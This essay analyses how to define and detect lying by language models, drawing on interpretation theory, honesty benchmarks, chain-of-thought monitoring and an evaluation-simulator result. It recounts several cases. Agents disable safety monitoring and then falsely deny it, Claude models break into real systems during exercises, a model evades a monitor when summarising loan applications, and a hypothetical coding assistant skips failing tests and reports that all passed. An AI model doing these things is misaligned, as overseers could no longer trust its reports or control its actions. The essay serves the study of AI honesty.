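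Ward and colleagues require only that the deceiver not believe φ, which is weaker than requiring the deceiver to believe that φ is false. This seems right for deception. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when it is in fact dangerous. Carson would say that Michael has deceived her. But a model can meet the same condition without having any view on φ, so a finding of deception under this definition doesn't show that the model said something it believed was false.

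The test for intention is easier to apply to a language model than to a person. Suppose a travel assistant earns a commission on hotels in Sydney and tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A researcher can rerun the conversation with a user who has already booked a room there. If the assistant then says "Canberra", it probably said "Sydney" to get the booking.

### Whether a best guess is honest

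Friedl and colleagues give honesty a formal definition too. Write Y for what the question asks about and o for what the agent has observed. The answer y is honest if and only if, for every possible answer ŷ:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o)

The probabilities are the agent's own, so an honest answer is whichever one the agent finds most probable.

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.40 that the capital of Australia is Sydney, 0.35 that it is Canberra and 0.25 that it is Melbourne. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty, the honest answer is "Sydney", although the model gives a 60% chance that this is false. Carson counts a false statement as a lie if the speaker guarantees its truth while believing that it is "false or probably false", so under his definition the same answer is a lie if the model states it flatly to the user.

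The definition also makes honesty depend on how we word the question, even when the model's credences stay the same. If we ask this model what the capital is, its honest answer is "Sydney". If we ask whether Sydney is the capital, its honest answer is "No", because its credence is 0.40 for yes and 0.60 for no.

Friedl and colleagues have a reply. They point out that a question like this can ask for several things, and that each calls for its own definition of honesty:

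- If it asks whether there is an answer the model believes, the model should say that there isn't one.
- If it asks for the model's credences, the model should give all three numbers.
- If it asks for an expected value, which makes sense only for quantities, the honest answer may be one the model is certain is wrong. A model that is equally inclined to think a bridge opened in 1920 or 1930 would have to say 1925.
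- If it asks for the model's best guess, the model should say "Sydney".

Friedl and colleagues define honesty for best guesses. The definition works well when both sides know that the answer is a guess. A racing tipster, for example, isn't lying when he names a horse with a 30% chance of winning. It works badly for assistants, because users usually take a plain answer to mean that the assistant believes it. They also say that honesty, unlike truthfulness, is always attainable, but every answer in their set-up names a value of Y, so the agent can't say that it doesn't know. An assistant can say, "My best guess is Sydney, but it's more likely to be somewhere else", which is honest on any of these definitions.

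The definition also presupposes a good deal of interpretation. It starts from the agent's own model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues assume contains the same variables as the developers' model. They acknowledge that without this assumption it is unclear what an honest answer would be, since the question might be about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. We need a theory of interpretation to determine what the agent's beliefs are about before we can compare them with its answers.

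### What each theory contributes

To show that a model lied, we need to identify the content of one of its states and give evidence that this state is a belief and that it was active when the model spoke. The traditional definition of lying also requires an intention to deceive.

| | Content | Attitude | Belief active at the time | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Partly | Assumes belief | No | No |
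| Rationality | Only up to a rearrangement of what words refer to | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, if we know the beliefs |
| Causal or informational theories | Mostly | Only in teleological versions | No | No |
| Combination | Mostly | Yes | Often | Often |

Causal theories are the strongest candidates for explaining what a model's states are about, but they don't settle whether a state about Sydney is a belief, a goal or a record of what the user thinks. A defender of teleological theories can reply that a state's function also settles this, just as function distinguishes a thermostat's temperature reading from its setting. This is a good reply, but a state gets its function from its history. A model's state could therefore have the function of a belief without playing any part in the answer the model is giving now, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery still has the function of detecting smoke.

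Lying requires more than saying something that conflicts with what you believe. Suppose Ana knows that a museum is closed on Mondays but, distracted, tells a friend to visit on Monday. She hasn't lied, because what she knew had no influence on what she said. Frankfurt observes that an effective liar uses what they take to be true to design the falsehood. So if a model is lying, its answer should depend on the belief that the answer contradicts.

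We could test this by changing the model's internal state so that it represents Sydney as the capital. A model that had been saying "Sydney" to mislead people would now have to name another city, while one that was only agreeing with an insistent user would still say "Sydney", though it would now be sincere.

An interpreter who applies charity can judge from a transcript alone whether a model lied, but the judgment may depend on how much weight the interpreter gives to true beliefs compared with sincere speech. One reply is that every inquiry has to start from some presumption. Courts presume that defendants are innocent, and this doesn't make trials pointless. The comparison is fair if further evidence, such as a motive for lying or an action that conflicts with what the model said, could overturn the presumption. When the transcript is the only evidence, the presumption determines the judgment,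 so a researcher who reports that a model told eight lies should also report what they presumed.

Rationality is most useful for understanding intention. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets us predict the third, but with a chat model we often know only the actions.

Ward and colleagues' test for intention can help distinguish two cases that look the same in the original conversation. In log A, the model says "Sydney" to avoid annoying the insistent user, and in log B, the user has convinced it. Suppose we rerun the conversation with a user who still claims to have grown up in Australia but adds that they will be happy with either answer. The model in log A no longer has a reason to say "Sydney" and should return to "Canberra", while the model in log B should still say "Sydney". The test isn't perfect, since a user who would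 be happy with either answer may also sound less certain, and so less convincing.

Combining the theories can therefore supply most of what the definitions of lying and deception require. The history of the model's training text helps settle what its words and states are about. We can identify its beliefs by their role in many different choices, and its intentions by changing what it stands to gain and observing how its behavior changes. When other evidence runs out, we can apply the principle of charity and presume that its beliefs and intentions are reasonable. This combination is close to Lewis's theory. Some cases will remain open because these constraints may conflict and nobody has said exactly how to weigh them.

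The table gives the verdicts on the five cases.

| Case | Charity | Rationality | Causal or informational theories | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, "Canberra" | Believes it is Canberra | Believes it is Canberra, if its other choices fit | The answer is about Canberra | Honest, if the model has beliefs |
| Insistent user, "Sydney" | Usually still believes it is Canberra | Depends on what it does when the user's opinion doesn't matter | States about both cities, with the attitude unsettled | Dishonest if the belief in Canberra is still active, otherwise mistaken |
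| Boastful tour guide, "Sydney" | Believes it is Canberra | Believes it is Canberra and wants to play the part | The line is about the real Sydney | Neither a lie nor a mistake, because the model isn't asserting it |
| Retrained model, "Sydney" | Believes it is Sydney, under the principle of humanity | Believes it is Sydney, if its other choices fit | Represents Sydney as the capital, or as what the text says is the capital | Honest but not truthful, if its other choices fit |
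| Trigger word, "Sydney" | Believes it is Canberra throughout | No reason for the answer, unless its plans change too | The trigger indicates nothing about Australia | No lie, and an honest mistake if its plans change too |

Whether the model in log A lies to the insistent user may also depend on which definition of lying we use. It asserts something it believes is false, so it lies on Fallis's and Stokke's definitions. On the traditional definition, it lies only if it intends the user to believe that Sydney is the capital. It may have no such intention, like Carson's student, who doesn't care what the dean believes.

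Smith and colleagues describe a real case that more clearly lacks an intention to deceive. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help them make a bioweapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It seems to have chosen an answer it knew was wrong, but a model that intended to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain what it was doing.

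They also discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, much like the trigger-word case. They compare it to an opossum playing dead, since the model seems to respond to a cue without trying to make Alice believe anything. But they mention that training might instead lead such a model to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right. The model would then be following what it takes to be the rules, and its wrong answer would be sincere.

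### Dishonest on every acceptable interpretation

Interpretations can differ widely and still agree about whether a model was honest. Similarly, people disagree about how little hair makes someone bald, but a man with three hairs is bald by any reasonable standard.

Smith and colleagues apply this to belief with an example. Someone arrives at the office without their keycard and says that they left it at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere in the house. But if they had instead told their boss that a thief took the card on the train, they would have been dishonest whichever of these beliefs we attribute to them, because all of them put the card at home.

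A model is determinately dishonest about p if, on every acceptable interpretation, it asserts p while believing not-p. An interpretation is acceptable if it satisfies the constraints about as well as any other, given all the facts about the model. The belief must also be active when the model asserts p, because otherwise Ana would count as dishonest about the museum.

The definition needs one adjustment, because the proposition p that a sentence expresses can differ between interpretations. On an interpretation that swaps Canberra and Sydney, "Sydney is the capital" means that Canberra is the capital. We should therefore hold the sentence fixed and ask, on each interpretation, whether the model asserts what the sentence means on that interpretation while believing it to be false. A swap that affects both the model's words and its internal states then doesn't change whether the model counts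 as lying.

Here is a hypothetical case that meets the definition. A coding assistant runs 40 tests on a program, and three fail. The assistant adds exactly those three to a list of tests to skip, then tells the user that all 40 passed. When we rerun the model from just after this message and ask which tests still need work, it names the same three.

Interpretations of the assistant could differ on whether its credence that all the tests passed is 0.001 or 0.05, whether it wants to please the user or just to finish the task, and whether it thinks the program or the tests are faulty. But any acceptable interpretation has to explain how it picked out the right three tests from 40, when there are 9,880 possible choices. The obvious explanation is that it knew they had failed. The rerun makes it unlikely that the assistant had forgotten this when it wrote to the user. If it also reports skipped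 tests separately on other occasions, we can rule out the interpretation on which it uses "passed" to mean "passed or skipped". It is therefore determinately dishonest. Whether it lied in the traditional sense may remain unsettled, because the interpretations differ on whether it wanted the user to believe the message.

In one version of the insistent user example, there may be no determinate answer to whether the model is being dishonest. Suppose the model only produces text. In reruns, it gives in more often to a user who cites an atlas than to one who gives no reason, but it often gives in to both. When we later ask it to address a letter to the Australian parliament for someone else, it writes "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half. Probes give readings near the middle of the scale. If no other fact about the model favours log A or log B, then on one acceptable interpretation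 it says something it believes is false, and on another it makes an honest mistake.

We should distinguish this from a case where we haven't gathered enough evidence. If a researcher has read only the transcript, both logs may fit everything the researcher knows, although an experiment would rule one out. The model might then be determinately dishonest without anyone being able to show it.

Someone could object that the definition makes dishonesty too hard to establish, since a single strange interpretation is enough to show that the model wasn't dishonest. For example, an interpreter could say that the coding assistant has no beliefs about tests and wants only to produce exactly the text it produces. Lewis's charity about desires rules this interpretation out, but an interpreter who requires only a fit with behaviour has to accept it. So the definition doesn't avoid the dispute about constraints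 on interpretation, but it does make the dispute more manageable, because anyone who denies that the assistant was dishonest has to produce an interpretation on which it wasn't and defend it.

### Defining honesty without belief

Some researchers avoid the problem of interpretation by defining deception by its effects. *AI Deception* (2025) counts a system's behaviour as deceptive if it leads a receiver to form false beliefs and to act on them in ways that benefit the system, leaving aside whether the system has intentions. Peter Park and colleagues similarly define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require the AI system to have beliefs or goals.

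These definitions are useful for assessing risk, since a false belief can harm a user whatever caused it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that Park and colleagues' definition is too coarse to explain why a model said something false. One model may repeat a misconception because its training made those words likely, while another may choose the same words because they will mislead the user. Developers need to know which happened to fix the problem, because more accurate training data might correct the first model but not the second.

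Honesty can also be defined without reference to belief, as consistency across contexts. On this definition, a model is honest about a question if it gives the same answer regardless of who asks, how they phrase it, or what they hope to hear. Researchers can measure this by comparing answers, without deciding what, if anything, the model believes.

The drawback is that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Suppose we ask two models for the capital of Australia in 100 contexts. One answers "Sydney" every time, although it sends every letter for the Australian parliament to Canberra. The other answers "Canberra" 95 times and "Sydney" in the five contexts where the prompt contains a convincing forged notice that the capital has moved. The first model is perfectly consistent but seems to be lying, while the second is less consistent but may have been honest throughout.

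This problem also arises with real models. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to claim any other identity. They think the prompt may have changed what Gemini believed. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity when told to stop role-playing. A simple consistency test would treat the two cases alike, since Gemini's account of itself changes with the prompt in both. If the prompt did change Gemini's belief in the first case, Gemini was sincerely mistaken when it said it was Qwen.

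We could improve the test by comparing only contexts that give the model the same evidence but different incentives. For example, we could vary whether the user hopes to hear "Sydney", or how obvious it is that researchers are testing the model. An answer that changes with the incentives is a bad sign whatever we think about belief. But to choose these contexts, we have to decide what counts as the model's evidence, which is already part of interpreting it. The model that always says "Sydney" would still pass the improved test. To catch it, we have to compare what it says with where it sends the letters, and the letters count against it only if they show what it believes.

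## Measuring and training honesty when beliefs are uncertain

Researchers who want to count lies across thousands of conversations can't run a full set of experiments on each one. The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues published in 2025, offers a shortcut. Each test item pairs a proposition with a prompt that gives the model a reason to deny it. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers ask the model about the proposition in a neutral conversation, where it gains nothing by preferring one answer. They treat its answer as its belief.
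2. They put the model under pressure, for example by casting it as the publicist of a company that the truth would embarrass, and ask a question that bears on the proposition.
3. Another model judges whether the reply affirms the proposition, denies it or avoids it.
4. If the reply contradicts the neutral answer, the researchers count it as a lie.

A model that says "Sydney" both times counts as mistaken, not dishonest, so the benchmark separates honesty from accuracy.

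The shortcut is reliable only if pressure changes what the model says without changing what it believes. The benchmark counts a lie when the model's statement under pressure differs from what it believed in the neutral conversation, but lying requires the statement to differ from what the model believes when it makes it. Suppose a model contradicts its neutral answer in 40 of 100 conversations, but in 10 of these it believes its new answer because the prompt convinced it, as a good forgery might. The benchmark would report 40 lies instead of 30.

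Checking a single proposition can also undercount lies. Smith and colleagues describe a benchmark item in which a model works for a church whose staff know about a rodent infestation. A visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model answered yes, but made up the claims that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary and that a pest control company was dealing with them. The item tested only the proposition that the staff knew, so the reply counted as honest. When Smith and colleagues had another model read whole transcripts and judge whether they contained lies, its verdicts often disagreed with the benchmark's labels. They think such errors matter less for comparing how often different models lie, which was the benchmark's original purpose, than for deciding whether a particular reply is a lie.

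### Habits, roles and changed minds

Smith and colleagues want labelled examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape alone. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden may whine when it doesn't need to go out, without considering what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude. We can often tell a habit from a bluff by changing what the audience believes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably following a habit.

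Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. It is harder to tell in this case whether the model was hiding its reasons or had simply picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries of some people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they say that only further experiments could settle it. One option would be to tell the model that the monitor is off. If it then mentioned nationality openly, it had probably been hiding its reasons.

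Role-play causes a different problem, since a model that is writing fiction isn't trying to deceive anyone. Smith and colleagues asked Google models to rate how realistic the MASK prompts were, along with prompts from real software developers. All the models except Gemma, the smallest, rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than the developers' prompts.

Asking whether a prompt is realistic may suggest that it isn't, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the prompt's author most likely had. It often answered AI safety researcher or machine learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This is better evidence because the question doesn't mention realism. However, it shows only how Gemini answers when asked, and Gemini may not have made the same inference while playing the part. If more capable models are better at detecting artificial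 prompts, a test that measured lying in older models may mistake fiction writing for lying in newer ones.

The prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues suspect this happened when they told Gemini that it was Qwen. But Gemini might have kept that identity just because it was obeying its system prompt, so the researchers also tried "Pretend you are Qwen". With that wording, Gemini dropped the identity when asked to stop role-playing.

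Obedience could also explain the results of this comparison. A request to stop pretending makes sense after "Pretend you are Qwen", but an obedient model could decide that it doesn't apply after "You are Qwen", since nobody had asked it to pretend. A better reason to think that Gemini's belief changed is that it did not keep implausible identities, such as political figures, in the same way. Gemini also gave up the Qwen identity when the researchers presented convincing evidence against it, though only after a lot of questioning. A model has little evidence about which company made it apart from its training and its system prompt, so under the principle of humanity this would be a reasonable mistake, but a researcher who compared Gemini's usual answer with its answer as Qwen would count it as a lie.

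### Ways around the labelling problem

One proposal is to look for any statement that the model makes but believes is false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Researchers would then not need to identify intentions and could collect examples more easily. This would miss some cases of strategic deception, contrary to what Smith and colleagues say, because people can also deceive with true statements, as Mary did when she told John that Valentino had been ill. Most of the original difficulties also remain, since researchers must still decide what the model believes, whether the prompt has changed those beliefs, and whether a line in a story counts as a false statement.

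Another proposal is to implant a belief by training, so that researchers know in advance what the model believes. But training doesn't always implant the belief, and researchers have to check whether it did with the same methods they would use for any other belief. Checking is especially hard if they have also trained the model to hide the belief. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect more than a model's assertions. For example, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a particular gender but not to say so, and the belief still influenced their behavior.

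Researchers could instead study agents doing realistic work, where an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a coding agent rewrites a test and then reports that the program passed, researchers have more evidence than a chatbot's answers would give them. But the agent's report also has more possible explanations. Training may have rewarded convincing reports, and the agent may have learned to write them without any plan to mislead.

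It is also possible that a detector trained on simple lies will work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody could show it without examples of strategic deception, and that a developer would want that evidence before delaying a release because of the detector.

They suggest one test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled players of a game that rewards lying should each win half the time. If researchers give one player a lie detector and that player starts to win more often, the detector provides useful information. They would still have to check whether it detects lies, because in Werewolf, where the werewolves have the most reason to lie, a detector could help just by identifying the werewolves.

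### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

The reasoning a model writes before it answers sometimes includes a plan to mislead the user. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but warned that the ability to do so might easily be lost. Smith and colleagues accept written plans as good evidence of deception in the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without writing them down.

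They object to using written reasoning as the only source of labels. Suppose a model deceives users in 100 conversations and writes down its plan in 70 of them. If researchers label the other 30 as honest, a detector that recognises only written plans will get a perfect score while missing 30% of the deception.

Written reasoning is also text the model produces, so a sentence such as "the user is wrong about this" doesn't have to express a belief. The reasoning is better evidence of what the model believes than the final answer is if the model needs to write the thought down to use it, can't easily control what it writes, and does something next that depends on what it wrote.

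Recent models meet the first two conditions less well. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

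The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models do this without being told. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, but saw no evidence that the model was hiding its reasoning in code.

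Another AISI study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, reports that models that broke the rules of cybersecurity tests often did not discuss the cheating in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote anything before the action that broke the rules.

An explicit plan to deceive is therefore still good evidence of deception, but the absence of one is weak evidence of honesty and getting weaker. Researchers can test the third condition directly by editing a model's reasoning and watching what it does next.

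### An agent that predicts its evaluator

Even if researchers could measure honesty perfectly on every question they can check, they would still have to train models to be honest about the rest. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A fact is latent here if the people asking can't observe it.

Friedl and colleagues begin by noting that when developers can check answers against the truth, rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones. For example, if an infallible video review checks all of a referee's calls, the referee does best by always saying what they believe. But this method requires someone to know the truth. The scoring rules that encourage weather forecasters to report their real credences have the same limitation, since nobody can apply them without finding out whether it rained.

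The theorem concerns questions that the evaluator can't always answer correctly. Its set-up has four parts:

- The agent observes some information, o, and answers a question about a variable, Y.
- An evaluator forms a best guess about Y, which we can call E. The agent gets 1 point if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise.
- In every situation that comes up in training, the evaluator's guess is correct. In at least one other situation it would be wrong.
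- An agent is robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected reward in every training situation.

Two different agents meet this standard:

honest agent: gives the y that maximizes Pr(Y = y | o)

evaluation simulator: gives the y that maximizes Pr(E = y | o)

The honest agent says what it finds most probable. The evaluation simulator says what it expects the evaluator to think.

In training, the evaluator makes no mistakes, so the most probable value of Y is always the most probable value of E too. The two agents therefore give the same answers and earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues assume that the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. It could therefore produce the evaluation simulator. When the evaluator would be wrong, this agent predicts the mistake and repeats it. Perfect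 feedback can't prevent this, because feedback depends on the agents' answers, which are identical in training.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that checks computer programs. In a version with invented numbers, an engineer labels 10,000 simple programs as correct or faulty without error, and both agents agree with every label. The developers then use the agent on 100 programs with subtle faults, and the engineer would notice the faults in only 20 of them.

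| | Agreement with the engineer in training | Subtle faults reported |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent that can find the faults | 10,000 of 10,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Evaluation simulator | 10,000 of 10,000 | 20 of 100 |

For one of the missed programs, the simulator might give a probability of 0.9 that the program is faulty but only 0.1 that the engineer would say so, so it answers "correct".

Adding the difficult programs to the training data would make things worse if the same engineer labelled them. The honest agent would agree with only 20 of the 100 new labels, while the simulator would agree with all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm, because if the engineer mislabels one program in 20 by chance, the most probable label for each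 program is still the right one.

The theorem shows that this kind of training can't guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't give the probability of getting a dishonest one, so the word "impossibility" can make the result sound stronger than it is. We often learn the intended rule from a finite set of examples, even though other rules fit them too. Real training methods also favour some solutions over others. If they favour honest agents, developers may usually get one, but they couldn't tell from perfect training scores whether they had.

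The theorem also relies on the shared-variables assumption behind Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty. Here, "faulty" has to mean the same to the agent as it does to the developers, which sets aside most of the problem of radical interpretation. If an agent classified programs differently, we would first have to work out which of its states, if any, were about faults. Without the assumption, it would be harder to say which agent was honest, and training for honesty would be no easier.

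The proof needs only one possible agent that knows about the faults and hides them. A real simulator, trained to match the engineer, might never have learned to recognise faults that the engineer misses, since its reward never depended on them. It would then call a faulty program correct without lying. To test whether it knows about a fault, we could ask it to write an input that makes the program fail, or to use the program in some task of its own. If it avoids the faulty part of a program it has just called correct, it probably knew about the fault.

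That test shows the kind of evidence that the theorem leaves available. The result applies to training that depends only on the agent's behaviour and is indifferent between capable agents, and developers can try to escape either condition:

- They can use the agent's internal states. The two agents give the same answers in training, but one works out whether the program is faulty and the other works out what the engineer will say. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.
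- They can improve the evaluator. Astronomers had inferred that Neptune existed before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Better tools likewise turn some latent facts into observable ones, though probably never all of them.
- They can plant faults that they know about but the engineer would miss. This distinguishes an honest agent from one that predicts the engineer. It doesn't distinguish an honest agent from one that predicts the developers.

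Examining the agent's internals brings back the doubts about whether a probe has found truth or what people commonly assert. This distinction matters especially with an evaluation simulator, because it tracks one particular person's opinion.

### What Claude believed about its surroundings

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic said in its first report that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

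The models had good reason to believe the prompts at first, much as Gemini had reason to believe that it was Qwen. The important question is what they believed as contrary evidence built up. If a model sincerely believed that its surroundings were simulated, strong evidence against this should have changed both what it said and what it did, and its answers shouldn't have depended on who would read them. Anthropic tested these predictions by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. The table compares Claude Mythos 5 with an internal research model of similar ability.

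| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that separate copies judged to be real, seeing each piece alone | 79% | 66% |
| Evidence that the model called real during the incident | 1% | 31% |
| Effect of hints about whether the surroundings were real | Changed what it said much more than what it did | A fictitious company name in place of the real one cut its rate of stopping from 5.5% to 0% |
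| Effect of an explicit statement that they were real | Gave up the harmful step it had planned | Stopped every time |

The figures in the first two rows aren't quite comparable, because those for the research model cover only the period when it was considering whether the internet was real. Anthropic also put the explicit statements in different places, in a tool's output for Mythos 5 and in the model's own reasoning for the research model.

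The evidence for a sincere belief is stronger for the research model. The model always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the surroundings were real, and never stopped when Anthropic wrote that they were simulated. Its written reasoning therefore guided its actions, which is the third condition for treating such reasoning as evidence of belief. The belief was still poorly founded, since separate copies of the model interpreted the same evidence differently. Part of the explanation may be that the model had no way to give up. When Anthropic let it end the task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of finding that its original target had disappeared.

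Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. The 79% shows that the model could recognise the evidence, but those judgments came from other instances that had not been through the long task, so they show only what this instance was in a position to believe. In one of the reruns, signs of a real system raised the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. The stated belief seems to have had no effect on its choices.

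But a reckless model with a genuine belief could behave in the same way. Suppose it proceeds whenever its credence that the target is real is below 0.9. Hints that raise the credence from 0.1 to 0.6 will change what it says but not what it does, while an explicit statement that the target is real will stop it by raising the credence to 0.9 or above. This fits the last row of the table. It is harder to explain why a model that already knew the truth and didn't care would stop when told, unless it had been using the lack of an explicit statement as an excuse.

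Other results count against complete sincerity. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to follow-up questions, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. Mythos 5 had the same evidence each time, so the difference came from the stated audience. Anthropic also used tools that translate activations into text, and found signs that Mythos 5 represented its surroundings as real in 44 of the 234 actions where it referred to them as simulated. The tools' output sometimes contains fabrications, and Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

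The model may also have believed different things at different times. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to about 88% of its answers, and later in almost none. Perhaps it was unsure at first that it was in a simulation and later convinced itself. Anthropic's criticism of the model applies either way. Even if the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, it was reckless because it never properly tested that belief before acting on it.

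The incident also shows a danger in relying on written reasoning. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated.

### A false denial

ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

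The denial was a lie only if the agent believed, when it answered, that it had weakened the monitoring. It may not have believed this, because software often replaces the earlier part of a transcript with a summary during long tasks, and the summary may have left out the change. Anthropic found sudden shifts, after such summaries, in what Mythos 5 claimed to believe.

The agent might also have remembered the change without thinking it weakened anything, particularly if it thought it had permission. When AISI asked models about their rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests, the models often described their actions as allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

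OpenAI could try to separate these explanations by rerunning the agent from just before the denial. The table shows what we would expect.

| Test | The agent has no record of the change | It doesn't regard the change as weakening | It is lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to put the settings back as they were | Has to search for what changed | Reverses the change directly | Reverses the change directly, if it isn't also hiding what it knows |
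| Ask whether it changed that particular setting | Denies it or says it doesn't know | Admits it | Probably denies it |
| Tell it that admitting the change carries no penalty, then repeat the original question | Still denies it | Still denies it | More likely to admit it |

No single row is enough to show that the agent lied. An agent that reverses the change directly has the information, but it may have misunderstood the question. A determined liar could pretend to search, or deny the change whatever the penalty. The best evidence of a lie would be an agent that reverses the change without searching, denies having touched the setting when asked about it by name, and admits it once admitting it carries no penalty. Its written reasoning might also include a plan to conceal the change, but the lack of such a plan would not show that it was honest. These reruns require the transcript up to the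 moment of the denial, and without it we could say only that the denial was false.
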